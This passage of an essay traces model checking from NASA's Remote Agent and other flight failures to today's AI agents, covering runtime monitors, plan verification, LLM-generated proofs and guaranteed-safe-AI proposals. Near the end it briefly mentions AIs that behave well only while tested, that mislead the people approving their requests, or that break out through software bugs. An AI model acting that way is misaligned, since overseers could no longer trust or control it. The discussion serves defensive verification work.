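"Yes" appears often in the last column, but that is partly hindsight. Writing a property for a failure is easy after it has happened, but before the flight, engineers would have had to pick that property out from thousands of equally plausible ones. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* gives the example of F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 when the aircraft crossed the international date line. Prokop doubts that anybody would have written a requirement about the date line, and thinks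 a realistic test was the better way to find the error.

These engineers had some general warning. Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) studied errors in the software of two earlier NASA probes, Voyager and Galileo. One common type was a wrong value in a condition or limit, and 73 percent of the errors connected with conditions were relevant to safety. Another was a missing operation, often a check that input data was reasonable. NEAR's threshold was an error of the first type and Schiaparelli's altitude of the second. A reviewer could have used these findings as a checklist, asking where the number for each limit came from and which values of each input were impossible.

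Prokop's survey covers 55 software incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90 percent of them in aerospace. It includes Pathfinder and ispace but not NEAR or Schiaparelli.

| Where the error originated | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Code or logic | 58% |
| Stored data and parameters | 16% |
| Unexpected sensor input | 15% |
| Commands from operators | 11% |

Concurrency errors like those in the Remote Agent's executive made up at most 18 percent of the incidents, since the category that contains race conditions and priority inversion also includes ordinary programming mistakes. Prokop judged that additional code could have prevented the problem in 40 percent of the incidents. A tool that checks existing code against existing requirements is poorly suited to finding these problems, because the requirement is often missing as well as the code.

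These shares depend on subjective judgments, as Prokop acknowledges, and on which incidents became public. They also leave out errors engineers fixed before flight. Concurrency errors may make up a small share partly because programmers have long worried about them.

### Adding lost messages and bad sensors

A model of a program's surroundings can include lost messages and faulty sensors, and it doesn't have to describe them accurately. Holzmann, for example, considers a program that reads files over an optical fiber. A detailed model of the fiber's errors could need several thousand states. He replaces it with a single-state process that may, at any moment, lose, duplicate or distort a message, or cut the connection. This abstraction is safe because the process can do everything the real fiber can do.

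The same approach would have exposed the Remote Agent's lost message and NEAR's missing command without anyone having to know why the message disappeared or the burn aborted.

One cost is the size of the search. If each of ten sensors can be working or broken, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the model may have up to 1,024 times as many states. Allowing at most one broken sensor reduces this to 11 combinations but hides any failure that needs two. Messages are expensive as well. A buffer with room for eight messages of three types can be in

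1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3⁸ = 9,841

states, and two such buffers can be in about 97 million.

Another drawback is that the checker reports runs that could never happen. No program can work over a fiber that loses every message forever, so Holzmann has SPIN ignore runs in which the losses never end. The first clock model in the K9 trial also produced impossible runs.

If a model of a lander lets the gyroscopes return any value for any length of time, almost every design that depends on them will crash in some run. Engineers have to limit the fault to get a useful result, and Schiaparelli's engineers would presumably have limited saturation to 15 milliseconds. That limit would have been wrong, and the checker could not have detected the error.

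They could instead have used the model to find how long the design could survive saturation, by raising the limit on its duration until the property failed. The calculated altitude turns negative once the error in orientation passes 90 degrees. At the illustrative rate of 150 degrees per second, ignoring the lander's real motion, that takes 0.6 seconds. The gyroscopes' supplier could have measured on a test bench whether the saturation flag can stay set that long.

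## How much was found for the effort, and how far can the record be trusted?

On the Remote Agent, model checking found far fewer errors per week of work than ordinary testing. The 1997 SPIN study took about 13 person-weeks and produced five findings in 3,000 lines of code, or roughly one every two and a half weeks. Bernard and colleagues report that formal testing of the whole system took four half-time engineers six months, or about 52 person-weeks, including the time to write the tests and the testing tools. Between April 1997 and April 1999, the project filed 580 problem reports. Of these, 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive, 85 Livingstone, and the rest the simulator, the interfaces and the whole system. If the four engineers had found everything in those reports, their rate would have been 11 problems per person-week, nearly 30 times that of the SPIN study.

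This comparison overstates testing's advantage because the reports cover two years, developers filed some of them, and a few were only requests or reminders. But even if only a tenth of the reports were bugs that the four engineers found, testing would still be ahead by about three to one.

The ranking reverses for the code that SPIN actually checked. That code belonged to ESL, the executive's programming language, which accounted for hardly any of the 580 reports even though SPIN found four concurrency errors in it. (Part of the reason may be that the developers fixed some of those errors early on, which left fewer for the testers to find.)

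### Why errors per week mislead

An error that the next test run would have caught counts as much in these rates as one that would have reached space. If a method finds 100 errors, and later tests would have caught each with 99 percent probability, it keeps an average of one error out of the flight software. A method that finds only four errors, each with a 10 percent chance of being caught by later tests, keeps out an average of 3.6.

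These percentages are invented, but the developers thought testing would probably have missed the 1997 errors. After the flight, Bernard and colleagues wrote that subtle timing bugs can stay hidden for years.

The deadlock did not appear in thousands of ground tests but occurred within a day in flight, so an error too rare for testing to catch can still matter in a short flight.

The study was also cheap compared with the project. The Remote Agent cost $8 million: $500,000 for a demonstration in 1995, $4.5 million while it was still meant to be Deep Space 1's flight software, and $3 million for the flight experiment. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the study's 13 weeks cost $50,000, less than 2 percent of the flight experiment's budget.

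But the study covered very little code. Lowry's *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* gives the size of Mars Pathfinder's flight software as 160,000 lines. Modeling all of it by hand at the 1997 rate would have taken one person 13 years, even if larger programs were no harder to model per line.

Language models may have reduced this effort. Garner's *A Bug on the Dark Side of the Moon* describes using Claude to condense 130,000 lines of Apollo guidance code into 12,500 lines of specifications. These pointed to a lock that the code fails to release after an error, much like the ownerless lock that SPIN found in the executive.

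### Check the engine, test the models

Bernard and colleagues concluded that a project should check its engines with formal methods before anyone builds domain models on top of them. They admitted that this is expensive, but the engine stays the same from mission to mission, so the missions can share the cost. If checking the engine takes E person-weeks and testing each mission's domain models takes M, then each of n missions pays

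E/n + M

With E at 100 person-weeks, the engine's share is 100 for a single mission and 20 for each of five.

The team was fairly satisfied with testing as a way to check the domain models of the executive and Livingstone. Those models consist largely of parts that hardly affect each other, so testers could check each part separately. The planner's model was more difficult because parts built on conflicting assumptions could interact in unexpected ways. The team asked for better tools to validate models and called early work on using formal methods for this very promising.

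The cost argument depends on there being more missions. Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, called the flight a technological success but a political disaster. He said it was still the only time an interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control. In Bell's interview, he adds that the autonomy project was canceled afterward and never flew again. Livingstone had other uses, including the models of the Mars fuel plant and the X-34, but a full check of the executive might have had only one mission to justify its cost.

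Reuse also carries a risk that the formula leaves out. Lowry, who took part in the 1997 study, warns that software that works in one setting isn't necessarily safe in another, and gives the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer that couldn't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a much greater horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, and about 40 seconds into the launch sequence the conversion failed in both the main and the backup system. The rocket then destroyed itself.

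A proof about an engine likewise holds only for the inputs it assumes. Each new mission would have to show that its inputs fit those assumptions, which takes some work but should take much less than repeating the proof.

The number of errors in the engines is unclear. According to Bernard and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of the planner's 233 reports concerned its engine, which makes at most 23. Smith, Feather and Muscettola counted 57 engine bugs among 193. Smith and Muscettola co-wrote both accounts, so the counts may differ only because they defined the boundary between the engine and its interfaces differently each time.

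If the higher count is right, ordinary tests could find many errors in the planner's engine. The case for formal methods is stronger for the executive, where concurrency can make tests miss errors. That seems a better reason to check the executive than reuse alone.

### What else could thirteen weeks have bought?

The alternative that takes the least effort is a coding rule. A ban on bypassing ESL's constructs, for example, might have prevented the flight deadlock. A rule might also have helped Mars Pathfinder, which had trouble with priority inversion. Priority inheritance, the standard cure, temporarily raises the priority of a task that holds a lock an urgent task needs. Lowry reports that the engineers had left it out of one critical process to make that process faster.

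The drawback is that somebody has to know the dangerous pattern before writing the rule. Priority inversion was well known, but the executive's lock-release error is a harder case because the programmers already had a rule about interrupts and overlooked only one exception to it. A checker can find such an exception even if nobody suspects it.

Random testing is another candidate, since it helped JPL find many errors in file systems after attempts at proof had stalled. But those tests mostly varied the operations and the hardware failures. To find a race, testers also have to vary when the scheduler switches tasks, as the testers in the K9 trial did when they found two previously unknown deadlocks.

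A simpler design can remove a whole class of errors. *Mars Code*, an article on the Curiosity rover's software, lists a clean architecture among the standard precautions against risk and recommends formal methods for race conditions and deadlocks. The executive's daemon could have compared the lock table with the database once a second, whether or not anything had changed. It would have needed no event counters, and a broken condition could have gone unnoticed for only about a second. The checks would have used some processor time on a slow computer.

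Nobody has compared all these options on the same code with the same number of hours. Rules seem most worth the effort for known error patterns, and model checking for a small concurrent core whose errors are still unknown. The two also work well together, because one counterexample from model checking can supply a rule for all later code.

### Who wrote the accounts

Much of the evidence comes from people who built the tools. Havelund and Visser helped develop Java PathFinder, Pecheur helped write the translator for Livingstone's models, and Holzmann created SPIN. Garner's company develops the specification language used on the Apollo code. Even the developers' praise for the 1997 study comes from papers by the verifiers. Nayak and colleagues don't mention the study in the developers' own account of how they validated the Remote Agent.

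The developers also had an interest in how the record looked, because they wanted future missions to adopt the Remote Agent. They presented the planner's unexpected behavior in flight as a sign of robustness, and the quick redesign after the deadlock as further evidence that the technology worked. The verifiers benefited if the deadlock looked serious and the developers if it looked minor, but both groups say that it came from a missing critical section and that extensive testing had not caught it.

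Publication probably favors searches that find errors. Suppose 20 teams each check a program and five find errors. If all five publish but only three of the other 15 do, readers see errors in five of eight programs, or 63 percent, when the teams found errors in 25 percent.

Some published searches found nothing, including the search of Earth Observing 1's planning model and the Verimag study of the K9 executive. Pecheur describes another, in which JPL's formal methods group put about 60 message logs from Remote Agent tests into a database and wrote the flight rules as queries. Each query took around two minutes, and every log satisfied every rule. The result is reassuring about those runs, but it doesn't cover orders of events that the tests never produced.

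It is also hard to tell how much code went unchecked. The 1997 study started with 3,000 lines, but its model kept only the operations on the lock table. Holzmann estimates, according to Communications of the ACM, that about two defects per 1,000 lines remain in finished software, which would mean six in 3,000 lines. The executive was still at an early stage and SPIN searched only part of its behavior, so the five findings were probably not all there was to find.

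### How the details drifted

Accounts of the same events often disagree, sometimes by a large factor.

| Detail | Versions |
|---|---|
| Bugs found before flight | 100–200 in 18 months (Havelund and colleagues); 580 reports in two years (Bernard and colleagues); over 800 in six months (Nayak and colleagues) |
| Failure cases used to test Livingstone | hundreds (Nayak and colleagues); 110 (Bernard and colleagues) |
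| Labor to build the 1997 model | 12 person-weeks (Havelund and colleagues); 1.5 work-months (Pecheur) |
| Time to build the 1999 model | about 2 hours (Havelund and colleagues); 3 hours (Pecheur) |
| Distance from Earth during the experiment | about 75 million miles (Rayman); more than 60 million (NASA); 60,000 (Visser and colleagues) |

One estimate puts the number of bugs at 100 to 200 and another at more than 800, so the testers' 52 person-weeks yielded somewhere between 2 and 15 bugs each. The formal bug reports are consistent, since Nayak and colleagues list 211 planner reports and 22 later change requests, which add up to the 233 in Bernard's table. Nayak and colleagues also say that developers often fixed bugs without reporting them, which may explain how the total could exceed 800. The estimate of 100 to 200 looks too low for the whole project, because the planner alone had 211 reports.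 It may cover only some of the tests.

The 1997 modeling work took six calendar weeks, so the two figures for it probably differ because of a mix-up between labor and calendar time. Treating Pecheur's figure as labor would nearly double SPIN's apparent yield per unit of labor.

Visser and colleagues put Deep Space 1 at 60,000 miles from Earth, a harmless mistake that is easy to see. At that distance the probe would have been a quarter of the way to the Moon, and a radio signal would have made the round trip in under a second. They most likely dropped three zeros from "60 million", a number that also appears in the subtitle of Garret's talk. Even 60 million is too low, since according to Rayman's log the probe was more than 74 million miles away on the day the experiment began.

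Smaller changes in wording can affect the argument more. Nayak and colleagues wrote that the deadlock had not occurred in thousands of previous "races" on the ground, which Havelund and colleagues changed to thousands of "runs". One run can contain many races, so the later wording makes the testing sound more extensive, although a team member did separately mention about 3,000 ground runs. Several accounts, including Pecheur's article, also drop the "probably" from the developers' view that testing would probably not have found the 1997 errors, which makes a judgment sound more like a fact.

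### What survives these doubts

Readers can check the main finding without relying on anyone's estimate or memory. Havelund and colleagues printed the LISP code of both the daemon and the task that deadlocked in flight, and it shows that each tests an event counter and then waits without protecting the gap between the two steps. They also printed much of the small Java model, enough for a programmer to rebuild it and repeat the search.

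The verifiers had reported the five errors they found by April 1998, more than a year before the flight, so hindsight can't explain the 1997 result either. Rayman, who had no stake in model checking, wrote in his log the day after the deadlock that all the extensive ground testing had missed a mistake in the software's logic.

The figures for effort are less certain, but the disagreements about the SPIN work are no larger than a factor of two.

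The yield, five findings in 13 weeks, is the figure least likely to hold for other projects. It came from one young, highly concurrent program, and nobody knows how many similar searches found nothing and went unpublished.

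## What carries over to today's AI agents?

The methods that worked on the Remote Agent's executive carry over well to the code around an AI agent. They are much less useful for the language model that makes the agent's decisions, because it contains no domain model that an engineer could read or translate for a checker.

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Ordinary code turns it into an agent by giving it a task and a list of tools, such as "search the customer records" or "send an email". When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the code runs the tool and adds the result to the text. This loop repeats until the model outputs a message that it has finished. Larger systems run several loops at once as sub-agents, each with part of the task.

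| Part of the Remote Agent | Closest part of an AI agent | What engineers can check formally |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | code that schedules sub-agents, calls tools and retries after failures | deadlocks, races and locks that nobody releases |
| Planner | the language model | each plan, once it exists |
| Livingstone | the language model again, reading error messages | very little |
| RAX manager | code that enforces permissions and can stop the agent | that no forbidden request gets through |

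The Remote Agent's domain model contained an explicit rule that the camera couldn't take pictures while the ion engine was thrusting. A language model may well follow the same rule, but nobody can point to where it is stored. Pecheur's proposal to prove the reasoning engine correct and model check the domain model therefore can't be applied to a language model.

The argument for checking an engine once and reusing it applies better to the code around the model, because many agents can share one framework. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) notes that frameworks such as AutoGen and LangGraph make agents easier to build but typically don't enforce properties such as termination.

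*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case that resembles the 1997 study. Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Nobody has published how serious these problems were, so they aren't really comparable with the five findings from 13 person-weeks in 1997, but finding them clearly took much less effort.

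### A record that changes after the check

Suppose a company runs two sub-agents on its invoices. The payment agent pays approved invoices, and the review agent marks an invoice as disputed if the goods never arrived. The property is that a payment goes out only if the invoice is approved at that moment:

□ (payment sent → invoice approved)

The following order of events violates it:

1. The payment agent reads the record, which has the status "approved".
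2. The review agent finds that the goods never arrived and changes the status to "disputed".
3. The payment agent, which still has "approved" in its text, sends the payment.

The payment agent makes a mistake only if the dispute arrives after it reads the record and before it pays. If the dispute arrives earlier, the agent won't pay, and if it arrives later, the payment was correct when it went out. The executive's daemon had the same problem, because an event could arrive between a test and a sleep.

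The gap is much wider here, since a language model might take 30 seconds to produce its next request. If a dispute arrives at a random moment in the same hour, it has a 1 in 120 chance of falling in the gap. The chance that 300 such tests would expose the race is

1 − (119/120)³⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

So testing should work better on this kind of race than it did on the Remote Agent's, if the testers think to include a dispute. The race would also cost the company money more often.

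Putting the check and the payment in one critical section would fix the error, but the record would stay locked while the language model generates text. If the payment agent stopped halfway, it could leave a lock with no owner, as in one of the 1997 counterexamples.

A better design puts the check in the payment tool. Each record gets a version number that goes up with every change. The payment agent reads version 7 and includes that number in its request. The tool locks the record, confirms that it is still at version 7 and approved, sends the payment and releases the lock. If a dispute has raised the version to 8, the tool rejects the request and the agent has to read the record again.

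After this repair, the property holds whatever the language model does. Even an invented version number does no harm, because the tool also checks the status. The guarantee requires that no other tool can send money and that every program that changes the record respects the lock.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 66 tasks for races of this kind. Researchers rewrote the prompts, monitored the data for changes, and combined checks and actions into single tools. Together these measures cut the share of runs with the flaw only from 12 percent to 8 percent. Combining a check with its action should remove the race wherever it can be done, so most of the remaining flaws probably involved steps that nobody had combined. Some steps can't be combined. For example, a website can change a page after a browser agent reads it but before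 the agent clicks on it.

### Model checking the coordination

Sub-agents can also deadlock. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model design the coordination between agents, then checks the design for errors with a model checker.

Claude Opus 4.6 received a description of a task and listed the agents, locks and message channels. It then wrote a short program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. Wherever an agent would have to decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the program allowed every option. The model checker TLC tried all the options in every order and returned any counterexample to Claude so it could repair the program.

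*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a tool called AgentVerify, which treats the language model as an oracle that may give any answer. Holzmann's one-state model of an unreliable optical fiber worked the same way. Engineers don't need to know how the language model chooses its answers, as long as the formal model they check includes every answer the language model could give.

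Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks, with three to seven agents each. Thirty designs passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In one common pattern, a coordinating agent stopped after receiving the expected number of messages, but another agent had to send an extra one because a tool had failed. The largest design had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

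These checks covered designs, and the agents still had to follow them. Xia and colleagues put each agent's verified program into its instructions and compared four ways of running the system. With GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, they made 432 runs of each:

| Setup | Coordination rules enforced by code | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
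| Instructions plus a monitor | only the listed channels and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Instructions only | none | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator that handles all locks and messages | all | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| A shared chat room | none | 29.3% | 32.6% |

TLC found no deadlock in any of the final designs, but 8.8 percent of the monitored runs still got stuck. Xia and colleagues attribute this to agents taking steps out of order, which the monitor doesn't prevent. Agents got stuck least often with the mediator, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so fewer than half of its runs met every objective.

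A separate comparison kept the monitor and varied only the design. On 15 tasks, 31.1 percent of runs with unverified designs got stuck, compared with 14.1 percent of runs with verified ones. This is decent evidence that model checking helped, although the same team built both the method and the benchmark.

The guarantee has other limits. By default, TLC allowed no more than three waiting messages per channel. It didn't check that the agents would ever finish, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting a draft. It also didn't check whether the agents did the work well. When a check ran out of time, Claude sometimes repaired the design by simplifying it, which could remove behavior the task needed.

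With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the setups with a monitor or mediator and by 30 to 36 points in the others. Enforcement therefore seems to matter more for weaker models. The best agents of late 2026 are far more capable than either model tested and probably stray from their instructions less often, but the experiment doesn't show how much less.

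### Blocking actions at run time

Runtime monitoring requires the fewest assumptions about a language model, because the monitor checks each action before the surrounding code carries it out. *AgentSpec* (Wang, 2025) proposes rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent asks to delete a file (trigger) outside its project folder (condition), the code could stop and ask the user (response). In tests, the rules prevented more than 90 percent of unsafe runs by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents that control robots. They added only milliseconds of delay.

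Other rules concern the order of actions. A shop might require an agent to confirm a customer's identity before giving a refund. With ◆ for "at some earlier time", the rule is

□ (refund → ◆ identity confirmed)

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that translates such rules into logical formulas. It then restricts the language model's output as the model generates it, so that the agent can't request a forbidden action. On several benchmarks, agents followed the rules in every case and did their tasks at least as well as with existing safeguards.

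That figure measures conformance to the rules as someone wrote them. If the identity tool confirms the wrong person, the refund still conforms.

A monitor that only blocks actions also can't make an agent do what it should, so it would not have helped when the deadlocked Remote Agent failed to send a command. *Soteria* (2026) partly addresses this by combining a monitor with a plan that has already passed a check, which gives the agent another way to continue if the monitor blocks a request. A language model translates written policies, such as an airline's, into formal conditions for each tool. After validation, agents can reuse these conditions for every task in that domain.

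### Checking a plan before anyone follows it

Checking a plan is often easier than checking the planner that produced it. The Remote Agent's testers relied on this when they used a program to check every plan from their tests, and this advantage matters more when the planner is a language model.

In *VeriPlan* (2025), a language model writes a plan at a user's request, and the user confirms a set of rules and how strict each one is. The system translates the plan and rules for a model checker, which looks for rule violations in each state of the plan. The system sends any broken rules back to the user and the language model, which tries again. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model checking improved users' plans and satisfaction in a study with 12 participants.

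*As You Wish* (2026) describes a farm-robot planner that uses SPIN. One language model writes the mission plan, and a second one, not involved in planning, writes the temporal formulas that SPIN checks it against. The check should catch many mistakes by either model. But if both misread the farmer's request in the same way, the plan will pass. The wrong sign on Schiaparelli got through similarly, because it was in both the design and the code.

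These checks guarantee that the plan satisfies the stated rules. They assume that the agent will follow the plan and that the world will respond as predicted.

The survey found no study that used model checking on realistic long tasks, such as repairing a large program, where a plan may involve hundreds of actions. These plans are hard to check because an agent changes course when something fails. A fixed list of 200 actions is easy to check because it has only 201 states, but if each action can succeed or fail and later steps depend on all the earlier results, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible histories.

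A language model can also judge the plan. In one experiment covered by the survey, this caught up to 90 percent of faulty plans without raising false alarms. This check is easy to set up, but it doesn't guarantee that the plan is safe. According to the survey, a language model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it.

### Two drives on Mars

On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 meters along routes Claude had planned. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude worked on Earth, using orbital images and terrain slope data. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted a path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions.

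Before sending the drive commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Their main aim was to confirm that the commands were compatible with the flight software. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which was developed for earlier rovers, and that the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and checked for hazards.

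Neither account mentions formal verification. The figure of 500,000 measures how much the engineers examined, not how many different situations they simulated. A few simulations may well have been enough, because the engineers had one fixed route to check and could reject it if it looked bad. They did not have to show that Claude would always plan safe routes.

JPL writes that Claude created the route "without the input of human route planners", whereas Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. The rover drivers adjusted the route at one narrow corridor, where images taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The two accounts are compatible if JPL means only the first version of the route.

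The rover also had protection from its own navigation software, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. The drives are therefore good evidence that a language model can produce useful plans within a process that checks them, but they show little about what would happen without the checks.

### Proofs by the million lines

Until recently, proving a program correct took even more work than model checking it. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof of seL4, the 8,700-line operating system kernel that JPL's file-system engineers had cited, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. At that rate, proving Mars Pathfinder's 160,000 lines of flight software correct would have taken almost 370 person-years.

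Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. It doesn't matter how many mistakes a language model makes while writing a proof, because a proof checker rejects every invalid attempt and the model can try again.

This prediction largely came true the following year. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that its system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says the result can be trusted because Lean certified it and because human experts have read and understood the proof. Later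 that month, Levent Alpöge announced a proof, produced by Anthropic models, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says it is 17.4 million lines of Lean code long.

Progress on ordinary software has been just as fast. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. (Keles, in a blog post mentioned below, puts the total at a billion lines.)

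The method began with tests that the libraries already had. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Claude's proofs replaced the random sample with a statement about all inputs up to 64 megabytes:

for every input, the program never makes a memory error

While trying to prove such statements, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

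This work addresses two problems the NASA studies faced. The proofs apply to the compiled program itself, so nobody had to translate it by hand into a simpler model, as the verifiers did with the executive's LISP in 1997. The specifications came from existing tests, so nobody had to write one from scratch for each library.

The same division of labor works with model checkers. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), AI agents infer what each piece of code should do and decide how to check it, and a conventional tool runs the checks. This method found confirmed defects in heavily tested software without needing people to write specifications. But an inferred specification can repeat a mistake in the code. An agent that read only NEAR's faulty abort script might have concluded that the thrusters were supposed to stay in control.

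### What still has to be right

Properties such as "no memory errors" and "no deadlock" mean the same thing for every program and have become easy to check. Specifying what a particular program is supposed to do is harder, and a proof checker can't determine whether that specification is correct.

This problem exists even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because it lets all three numbers be zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have assumed so.

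Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, give an example of a language model translating a wrong calculation into Lean. The calculation started from 3ˣ = 5 and reached a false result. The translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so Lean could accept a proof of the false result. A proof that a lander is safe can be equally meaningless if it assumes that the gyroscopes never saturate.

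Formal models of software can go wrong in the same way. Tolmach and Klaus report on a benchmark in which language models wrote formal specifications of real systems. Almost all the specifications had correct syntax, but they scored only about 46 percent for agreement with the code. When Claude was asked to describe how one widely used program coordinates its copies, it essentially reproduced the general algorithm from the original research paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with the program.

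Human experts make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one side of a public dispute, alleges that the specification of a verified encryption library described a different function from the one in the official standard, and that the prover had been set to accept the relevant proof without checking it. Cryspen, which makes the library, responded by revising its documentation. Bhargavan (2026), writing on the company's behalf in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, stresses that developers should state exactly what they verify and what they assume.

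Even a correct proof of the right property depends on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes) describes a memory error in the runtime, the code that Lean programs need to run, including the verified compression program being tested. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have also helped expose flaws in Lean's own proof checker. Kleppmann had thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past such a checker.

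Lean's developers responded by adding four more proof checkers, so that a bad proof would have to get past all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of these and proved it consistent. This seems a good remedy for errors in the checkers, but it doesn't help when the specification is wrong, because all five would accept a valid proof that a system meets it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology but doesn't feel confident about a system just because someone calls it formally verified.

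### Could proofs make AI itself safe?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, proposes a much more ambitious use of these methods. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system stays within the specification.

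Supporters argue that tests can't cover everything a highly capable AI might do, and that an AI might behave well only while people are testing it. A proof avoids both problems. People don't have to trust the AI that writes it, because a separate program checks the proof. The world model can include many possibilities, as Holzmann's fiber did, instead of predicting exactly what will happen, and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

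Critics reply that nobody can describe the world or human intentions well enough for formal verification. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that a proof is about symbols, and its relevance to the physical world depends on how well those symbols match it. For an AI that can affect people's health, politics or beliefs, the formal model would have to include human biology and psychology. A word like "harm" has no agreed definition that a verifier could use.

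A simple bound shows how much depends on the model. If a proof limits the probability of harm to ε whenever the world model is right, and the model is wrong with probability δ, then

probability of harm ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in 20, the bound is about 5 percent, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

The flight failures mostly support the critics on this point. Schiaparelli's engineers had to model far less than the whole world, and they still had the wrong figure for how long a gyroscope could stay saturated. AI has made proofs much easier to produce, but nobody has shown a similar improvement in checking whether a world model is right. AI may help with that too, for instance by suggesting effects that engineers have overlooked.

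The supporters' case is stronger where an AI can act only through software. The invoice example needed no theory of human values, because the property concerned a status field and a payment tool. Engineers could similarly prove that an agent can't read certain files or send data outside a network, if they model the hardware and software correctly. Such a proof would not rule out the agent misleading the person who approves its requests, because the approval would look the same whether or not that person had been misled.

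At least some of the work has moved toward this narrower goal. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), an issue of a newsletter originally named after guaranteed safe AI, announces a turn toward AI security. The 123 verified libraries also fit this direction, because making ordinary software easier to verify makes it harder for an AI, or a person using one, to break out through a bug.
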